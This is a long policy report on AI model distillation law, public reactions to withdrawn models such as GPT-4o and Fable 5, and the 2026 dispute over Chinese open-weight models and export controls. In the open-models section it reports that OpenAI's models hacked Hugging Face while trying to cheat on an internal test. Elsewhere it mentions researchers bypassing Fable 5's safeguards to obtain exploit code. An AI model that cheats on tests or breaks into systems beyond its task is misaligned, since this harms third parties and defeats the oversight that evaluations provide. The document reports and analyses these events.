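| Trade secrets | Secret weights may qualify | Answers that anyone can buy are not secret |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | It prohibits unauthorised access to computers | A paying customer has authorisation |
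| Copyright | It protects work by human authors | A model's answers have no human author |

Copyright is the weakest of the four. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled. Engineers choose the data, design and settings, which is an argument for protection, but an automatic procedure sets each number. The answer would make little difference to distillation, because the student model's developer never copies the weights. It matters more for open-weight models, because without copyright a licence works only as a contract, which may not bind people who got the file from someone else.

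Trade secret law may give developers a claim against distillation. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that gathering so many quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single one. A developer could argue that a few of a model's answers are public but that millions of them together reveal a secret. Tiwari thinks this would stretch the ruling, because Compulife never agreed to the scraping, whereas an AI company sells its customers the right to ask questions.

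These gaps are widest when a rival opens an account honestly and pays for it. Anthropic, however, alleged that the companies used fraudulent accounts, and said it does not offer Claude commercially in China. On those facts, a claim for breach of contract looks much stronger, and the access may count as unauthorised. Enforcement would still be difficult, because an American court has little power over a company whose staff and assets are in China. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) also concluded that existing laws are probably not enough against organised copying with state links.

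### Theft or ordinary practice

People who call the copying theft start with how little it costs. Pat Harrigan, a Republican member of Congress, told CyberScoop that China may prefer to stay six to 12 months behind while American companies pay for the research. He estimated that following costs "5 to 10%" of what those companies spend. If followers can always copy this cheaply, leaders have less reason to spend on research, which is also the usual argument for patents.

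Anthropic also argues that copying is a security risk. It restricts what Claude will do for someone trying to build a biological weapon, and it expects few of those limits to survive in a copy. A student model could learn refusals from its teacher's answers, but a developer collecting useful answers has every reason to discard them. It is less clear how much dangerous ability a copy acquires. A joint British and American evaluation in July found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

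Other companies were more worried that governments would restrict a normal technique. That July, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed a letter on open models, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter called distillation "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and placed it in a long tradition of building on earlier technology. Many of the signatories profit when more companies build models. Meta had also changed its position, since its 2023 Llama 2 licence had forbidden this use.

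The disagreement was narrower than it sounded. The signatories accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern. Kratsios said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" and objected only to large-scale, covert copying. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in general. All of them condemn illegal copying, but courts have not yet decided how much of the copying is illegal.

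### The charge of inconsistency

Writers, artists and news organisations are suing American developers for training models on their work without permission or payment. Many critics think these developers have little standing to complain when someone trains on their models' output. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reported that the two companies were complaining about data theft and added, "yes, you read that right". The Chinese ministry spoke of a "double standard" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it named none.

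Developers have responded more fully to the lawsuits than to the comparison. They argue that training on other people's work is fair use, the exception that protected home taping. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge agreed for books that Anthropic had obtained legitimately, reasoning that training turned them into something very different. The judge ruled against the company over its permanent library of pirated copies, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

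In its complaint about Claude, Anthropic stresses the fraudulent accounts and broken terms as much as the training, which suggests another answer. A person can consistently think that a company may learn from a book it bought but may not lie to open an account. This is a good answer, but it applies only to the lying, so Anthropic's only complaint against a rival that deceived nobody would be breach of contract. The pirated library also makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that it differs from the distillers in how it got its material.

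If AI developers win their fair use cases, the rulings could even help those who distill their models. If training on a novel is lawful because the resulting model is so different from the novel, it is hard to see why copyright would forbid training on answers that nobody owns. The one distinction developers can still draw is that a distilled model competes directly with the model it learned from, but authors say AI-written books compete with theirs in the same way.

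### What pollsters have asked

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers, paid for the March 2026 poll that found wide support for AI guardrails and copyright protection. Jones reported that both had cross-party support and were more popular than the view that America must lead China in technology. The coalition's members want payment and control when developers use their work, so they had an interest in that result.

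The same coalition had surveyed people who voted for Trump in 2024. According to Mediaite's *Vast Majority of Trump Base Supports AI ‘Guardrail’ Regulation*, 87% wanted developers to get permission from writers and artists before training for-profit models on their work. Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025) reported the same 87% for a statement that people need protection "from being exploited", and few respondents would want to defend AI described that way.

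By contrast, a poll paid for by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, found support among British voters for rules that make AI training easier, according to Advanced Television's *British voters back AI-friendly copyright reform* (2026). The polls asked different questions in different countries, so they do not contradict each other, but each sponsor published the finding that suited it.

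Pollsters do not appear to have asked the public about copying AI models. Support for artists is a poor guide to opinion on this, because people who want developers to ask artists' permission might think AI companies deserve the same protection, or might think that Anthropic got what it deserved. Most Americans who downloaded free music in 2000 did not consider it stealing, and an AI company may attract no more sympathy than a record label did. But the copiers in this dispute are Chinese, and most people in the January 2025 poll wanted to ban exports of powerful models to China. A pollster could separate these attitudes by describing the copying company as Chinese to half the respondents and American to the other half.

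### What Washington has proposed

| 2026 | Measure | What it would do | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Name foreign companies that copy closed American models and allow sanctions on them | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously, but it has not passed |
| April | White House memorandum | Share information with American developers and explore penalties | In effect |
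| August | BLADE Act | Act against large-scale distillation by foreign entities | With the Senate Banking Committee |
| October | AI Cyber Defense Act | Have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance | New in the House |

The House bill from April is the most detailed. Officials would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible, and would then publish a list and report to Congress every year for three years. They would also vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List, which bars American firms from exporting to listed companies without a licence. The president could freeze a company's assets. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the bill's cost at $35 million through 2031.

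Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, sees most value in the reports, because the public evidence had so far come from the companies that say they are victims. It also warns that sanctions could hurt American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Developers also want to warn one another about suspicious accounts, but they share little because exchanging information with competitors could break antitrust law.

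The government has held back more to avoid friction with Beijing than for lack of legal power. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to theft.

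All three bills deal only with foreign copying. Tiwari wants Congress to cover American competitors too, with a narrow law that distinguishes copying from normal use by volume, pattern and purpose and leaves research alone. The October bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology draw that line, which is hard because a developer could receive the same 50,000 questions from a university team measuring its model's biases and from a start-up training a rival.

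## Users lose models they already had, August 2025 to July 2026

While American officials tried to stop foreign companies from copying closed models, customers were losing access to some of those models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, and in June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models three days after launching them. Customers may have objected more strongly than people who had never had access because they had already used the models.

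### The mug experiment

People tend to value a thing more once they have it, which economists call the endowment effect. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) measured it with coffee mugs. In one experiment, about half of 59 students were given a mug at random. The owners marked whether they would sell at each price on a list from $0 to $9.50, and the other students marked whether they would buy. The experimenters then drew a price at random and carried out the trades people had agreed to at that price, so nobody could gain by bluffing. The median owner wanted at least $5.75, and the median buyer would pay at most $2.25. If ownership had made no difference, 14 or 15 mugs would have changed hands, but six did.

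Buyers may have offered less because they had to spend their own money. Another experiment, with 77 students, therefore included a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. Owners faced the same two outcomes, since they too would go home with a mug or with money. The median owner wanted at least $7.12, while the median chooser preferred cash at anything above $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. Most of the gap between owners and buyers therefore came from owners' reluctance to give up their mugs. The researchers attributed this reluctance to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

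The size of the gap depends on how the experiment is run. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap disappeared for mugs when they gave people paid practice and kept their answers anonymous.

If the effect holds for AI, people will object more when a company takes a model away than when it never offers them the model. In the second experiment, owners valued the mug about 2.3 times as highly as choosers did. At the same ratio, if newcomers would value a model at $20 a month, people who already had it would want about $46 a month to give it up. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI models, and customers rent access to a closed model rather than own it. However, Kahneman and colleagues argued that people also feel a loss when an informal arrangement they expected to continue gets worse.

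They also expected no effect where an owner can easily buy a perfect substitute for less. How users react to losing a model should therefore depend partly on whether they think another one is as good.

The effect gives governments a reason to restrict a technology before people have it, as Congress did with digital recorders in 1992.

### OpenAI removes GPT-4o and brings it back

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from 13 May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

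*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, posted from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Some users wrote as if a friend had died. One creative professional complained that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to business.

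Lai then looked for what turned private complaints into demands for rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Much of this difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also used rights language. Posts that objected to losing a choice in milder terms were no more likely than other posts to use it. Lai treats the result as suggestive. People who are already angry may use both kinds of language.

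The posts are consistent with the endowment effect, but they don't separate it from other causes. After 15 months, many users had learned how to get good results from GPT-4o, so losing it meant spending time learning a new model as well as giving up something they liked. Learning could not explain the effect in the mug experiments because owners had only just received their mugs.

Many users said that newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and rejected it. If the paper is right, some users were probably objecting more to an unfamiliar style, or to the loss itself, than to a measurable decline in empathy. Their objections can still be reasonable, because people can prefer one style to another.

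### The second protest and the calls for weights

Even after GPT-4o returned, ChatGPT could override a user's choice of model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch conversations about sensitive or emotional topics to another model.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, that it had since made its newer models friendlier and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because by then only paying users could choose the model. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

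OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages. Business and education customers kept it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to the company. On 17 February, developers lost the version that matched ChatGPT's, but they could still use an older one through the API.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked around the February retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, so the size of the protest cannot explain why the first one succeeded. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice the second time and had newer models that most users already preferred.

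Of the posts, 27,560 made a specific demand. The table shows some of the demands, and a post could make more than one.

| Demand | Posts | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Explain decisions and answer users' concerns | 12,748 | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42% |
| Stop switching models or changing their behaviour | 5,746 | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 5,463 | 20% |
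| Preserve the model long term or allow independent use | 976 | 4% |

The last row combines calls to publish GPT-4o's weights with calls to run the model locally or preserve old versions, so fewer than 976 posts can have asked for the weights. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu had not yet checked its sorting of demands against that of human readers. But nearly 12 times as many posts asked for continued access, and sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

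Only a copy of the weights would have protected users from a third removal, but most people could not run a model like GPT-4o at home. Many may not have known that OpenAI could publish the weights, although it had published two open-weight models two days before it first removed GPT-4o. They used ChatGPT and wanted GPT-4o back in it.

Publishing the weights would also have had a drawback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. If it had published that version's weights, nobody could have withdrawn the copies people had downloaded.

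### Anthropic holds back Mythos and launches Fable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to selected partners to use in securing critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public, but hoped to offer models of similar ability once it had better safeguards.

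Anthropic did so about two months later, on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group that included the Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that might help with hacking.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cited an American official's confirmation that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order did not cover American citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality during a conversation, so it switched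 off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order went much further than the department's January 2025 export rule, which had let customers everywhere use models through an app or API. Under the order, a Canadian in Toronto was not allowed to use Fable 5 in June 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

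The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

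Anthropic replied with a marginal-risk argument. It tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. If so, a foreigner who lost access to Fable 5 could find and exploit those flaws with a Chinese model.

The argument covers only what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic described Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, as better at hacking than any other model. A method that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have added far more risk, and officials may have feared that one would follow. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no such method, although it admitted that someone would probably find one eventually. It also said that government researchers who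 tested the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

### How access came back

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described them as roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The service was slightly more restrictive when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

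OpenAI had meanwhile finished GPT-5.6, a family of three models. On 26 June it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. It objected to "this kind of government access process" becoming the long-term default. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the group included around 20 companies and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

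OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official replied that companies need no permission and cited an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. The official may have been formally right about GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion, because the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks before the preview.

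### Businesses look at open models

Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the restrictions sparked interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music company Stems Labs, said that when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which had been available for only three days, he realised "it's almost like a drug". His reaction fits the mug experiments, in which people valued mugs more as soon as they received them. But Mengad also called the model a game changer, so he may have been missing a much better tool.

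Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, said that depending on one leading model makes a product much less reliable. This is a different objection, since it applies equally to companies that never used Fable 5. Any firm that watched the order take effect within hours could conclude that it needed a second supplier. An open-weight model is an attractive backup because nobody can switch it off remotely. Michels said that no large company now buys from only one laboratory.

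Dawn also cited figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, and DeepSeek had a clear lead. Most of this fall cannot be a reaction to the order, which came on 12 June. If 33% is the average for June and the share had stayed at 55% until the order, it would have had to drop to about 18% overnight and stay there for the rest of the month. But the order removed only two models, which had been on sale for three days, and the three companies could still sell all their others.

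Price better explains the earlier part of the shift. Closed models were getting more expensive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. Users of an open-weight model pay for computing but pay no fee to its developer, and competition between hosts keeps the price down.

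Open models were also improving. Around the time of the order, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed models on several tests. Customers who moved to it in June may have done so because of the order, the price or the model's performance, and OpenRouter's figures do not show which.

The figures are also weak evidence about the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, while many large companies buy directly from a developer. The three companies' use could also have grown while their share fell from 55% to 33%. If total use of OpenRouter doubled over those months, their use would have risen by 20%.

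Some people doubt that open models will remain a fallback. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models like Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either. Officials in Washington were soon discussing limits on Chinese open-weight models too.

### Refused and withdrawn models compared

| Model | Restriction began | Had the public used it? | Who decided | What happened next |
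|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 August 2025 | Yes, for 15 months | OpenAI | Back within days for paying users |
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | Yes, though lately only paying users | OpenAI | Retired from ChatGPT |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | No | Anthropic | Similar model, with safeguards, public on 9 June |
| Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | Yes, for three days | US government | Back on 1 July |
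| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | No | OpenAI, at the government's request | Public on 9 July |

People who had never had Mythos Preview could be patient. Simon Willison, a software developer outside the group of trusted partners, wrote, "I can live with that." He found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time. Mengad reacted quite differently to losing Fable 5, as the endowment effect predicts.

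But these are only two people, and their situations differed in other ways. Anthropic had explained at length why it was withholding Mythos Preview, while the government issued its order without notice or a detailed reason. Willison was judging a company's caution about its own product, whereas Fable 5's users were reacting to an outside power. Any of these differences could make people angrier, even if they valued the two models equally.

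The government was also behind the restriction on GPT-5.6, but the public had not yet used that model. OpenAI and its would-be customers still complained, so people can resent a limit on a model they never had. A better test of how losing a model affects attitudes would be to give some people a model for a week, withdraw it, and compare their views with those of people who had only read about it.

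### Who should set the limits?

Few surveys have asked whether companies or the government should decide how people may use AI. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults in February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over military uses of Anthropic's models. According to *调查:大多数美国人认为应该允许科技公司设定人工智能限制* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute, 67% said private technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products can be used, even if the government wants to use them differently.

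Support was lower when the question set out the trade-off: 53% said companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said they must give the military full use. Letting companies set restrictions was favoured by 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans. Many respondents had probably not thought about the subject before, since 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

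The poll is only indirect evidence of attitudes toward the restrictions that followed. It was about whether a company may refuse the government, but in June the government was stopping a company from serving its customers. Someone who wants Anthropic to keep its models out of weapons could also want officials to keep a hacking tool away from criminals. The AI Policy Institute's survey of likely voters that June is more relevant to the restrictions because it covered government testing of new models.

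Support for company limits did not reflect much trust in companies either. Asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 22% of respondents chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% chose AI companies, and 14% chose the military. A quarter were not sure.

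## The dispute over Chinese open-weight models, July to December 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back online. K3 was the first Chinese model to rank above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 27 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In June the US government had forced a closed American model offline within hours. Nobody could do that to K3 once its weights were public, so American officials spent the rest of the year looking for other responses.

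### How far open models trailed in hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

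The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. AISI also runs simulated company networks, including one called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has only a few such networks.

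Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the test. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, had estimated that the same model was about eight months behind.

AISI cares about the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, companies with access to them can find and repair their own weaknesses. Once an open model has the same ability, attackers can use it without the developer watching. AISI warned that its figures were not a forecast of when open models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April.

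UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had given K3 a way in. In another test, which used 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never took control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average.

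K3 was therefore well behind, but the comparison probably overstates how useful the American models would be to a criminal, because the testers switched off outer safeguards that stay on for ordinary customers. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### Officials consider a ban

Four days after K3 came out, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Some officials had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models before, and K3 revived their efforts. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* lists the measures they had discussed:

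- adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List;
- publishing a security warning about the laboratories;
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed that the models were secure and accepted legal responsibility for any failure;
- using the Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains, for which officials had circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025.

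The hosting condition would have come close to a ban. Testing cannot prove that a model's billions of weights contain no hidden flaw, and few companies would accept open-ended liability for a model they offer cheaply.

Officials had dropped the earlier proposals because some thought more regulation would slow American innovation. By July 2026 several of those officials had left, and others concerned with national security had gained influence. David Sacks, the White House adviser, publicly took the other side, arguing that the largest closed developers already dominated the industry's revenue and now wanted the government to remove their competitors.

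Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that a ban could also conflict with the First Amendment, because Chinese models are freely available online. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case had raised the same legal problem in the 1990s. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security both suggested that the government use its own purchasing rules and publish what it knew about security risks.

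The White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary spent weeks on the question, according to a New York Times account that The Decoder summarised. They discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration set these ideas aside for the time being and turned its attention to American models.

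### The case for free publication

Much of the outcry came in the 24 July letter on open models, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted on X. The number of signatories grew from 25 to 77 by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and Lawfare later put it above 230.

The signatories of Nvidia's letter accepted that modified copies of a published model are hard to trace or withdraw, but argued that a prohibition would still make people less safe, because criminals already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability to prepare for them. They also argued that closed models fail too, and that relying on a few providers leaves everyone exposed when one fails.

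Events that year gave the signatories some support. Hugging Face, one of them, had needed a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in after hosted models refused to help. OpenAI confirmed in July that its own models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal test (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The developer of a closed model may be able to shut it down, but only after noticing what it has done.

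Forlini doubted that the companies were mainly worried about safety or democracy. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and two of its big customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less. Replit, which signed the letter, builds software tools on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the "price pressure" from Chinese ones. OpenAI sells closed models and would seem to gain from a ban, yet it signed a later version of the letter. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared government control over which models companies may offer. That is plausible, since officials had asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 a month earlier.

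### Anthropic's answer and the case for safety tests

Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and explained why he thought one would be useless.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for war or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so it makes no difference whether American companies use the models it publishes. His second fear is that criminals or terrorists will use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not prevent this, because attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

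This argument is especially credible coming from Amodei, since Axios had named Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies a ban would help. He also conceded that a ban would protect American developers from competition.

Amodei wanted the government to keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories' argument is stronger for hacking, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it.

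Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model be required to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies may offer it on the American market. Supporters of mandatory tests can point out that these judge a model by what it can do, whatever country it comes from, so a harmless Chinese translation model would pass.

A national test has the same weakness that Amodei found in a national ban. If a Chinese developer published a model that had failed the test, criminals would keep using it even after honest American companies stopped. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include China. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since China has as much reason as anyone to fear them.

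Testers would also have to decide what to test. The developer of a closed model can use filters and ban accounts, while an open-weight model has to be safe even after somebody removes its safeguards. A single standard would therefore be harder for open models to meet, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm but would also help closed developers commercially. Large companies already have staff who run such tests, so the cost would fall more heavily on smaller ones, although Amodei would exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities.

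### Tiered release

Some researchers wanted an option between publishing weights immediately and never publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should assess a model's risks to decide how open to make it, because nobody can take back weights once they are published. A developer might first give a new model to security teams, then offer it to the public through an API, and publish the weights only when defenders have had time to act or when tests find little danger.

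If open models normally follow closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, defenders have that long to repair what the new models can attack. A rule that made developers wait could lengthen this period, or at least stop it from shrinking further. Moonshot's release of K3 included a short delay of this kind. The company offered the model through an API first and planned to publish the weights 11 days later, and the British and American testers published their results in between.

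Tiered release would benefit whoever gets early access, usually large companies and government agencies. Closed developers would also gain, because they could sell access for longer before a free substitute appeared. One developer that refuses to wait can end the delay for everyone, as the students who replicated GPT-2 showed in 2019.

### What the August framework left out

The White House set out a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August that the framework excluded open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI, told Axios, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." The framework depends on developers cooperating voluntarily, and officials had little reason to expect Chinese companies to do so.

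A writer in Tech Policy Press was convinced by the industry's arguments against banning open models, but thought they did not justify exempting those models from duties to reduce foreseeable risks. The exemption also had the odd result that officials would review only the models whose developers could still correct mistakes after release.

The government kept testing Chinese open models, because anyone can download one and test it without the developer's help. But it had no way to act on a bad result, a problem export lawyers took up that autumn.

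### What export controls can still reach

In September, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Following a model from training to use shows where those chokepoints are.

1. **Before publication, the weights.** While an American developer keeps its weights private, the Commerce Department can require a licence for sending them abroad. In June it treated even use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export. That order's legal basis was shaky. According to Harvard Law Review, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners.
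2. **At publication, nothing.** Published software is generally outside the export rules. Even if officials changed that rule, they could not retrieve copies that people abroad had already downloaded.
3. **After publication, private modifications.** An American company that fine-tunes a published model and keeps the result to itself has created new, unpublished weights. Officials can in principle control exports of those.
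4. **The chips.** Holding K3's 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each takes at least 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory apiece. Exports of such chips to China already need a licence. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and the department announced a rule in November to stop this, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Controls on chips do little about small models, which run on ordinary computers.
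5. **The developer.** Putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List makes it harder for the company to buy American chips, software and technical help for its next model. It does not affect copies of the current one.

These steps do not cover American companies' use of Chinese models, because downloading a file from China is an import. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, under a licence that allows almost any use, even though the company was already on the Entity List. Axios, however, wrote that listing a laboratory would effectively cut off American access to its models. Listing could still frighten companies away, because sending a listed developer a detailed bug report might count as an illegal export.

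To restrict domestic use, the government would need other powers, such as supply-chain rules, sanctions or purchasing rules. Purchasing rules have the firmest legal basis because the government can choose its own suppliers without restricting what anyone else downloads.

### What American companies were using

In April, two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating why American companies use Chinese models. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that drew on briefings and documents from three companies.

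| Company | Business | What it did with Chinese models | How it described the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Short-term rentals | Used Alibaba's Qwen in customer support | Most of its AI is American; Chinese models run only through US-based providers |
| Anysphere | Cursor, a coding tool | Built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Will explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk" |
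| DoorDash | Food delivery | Approved and used several families of Chinese models | Treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks the files for tampering |

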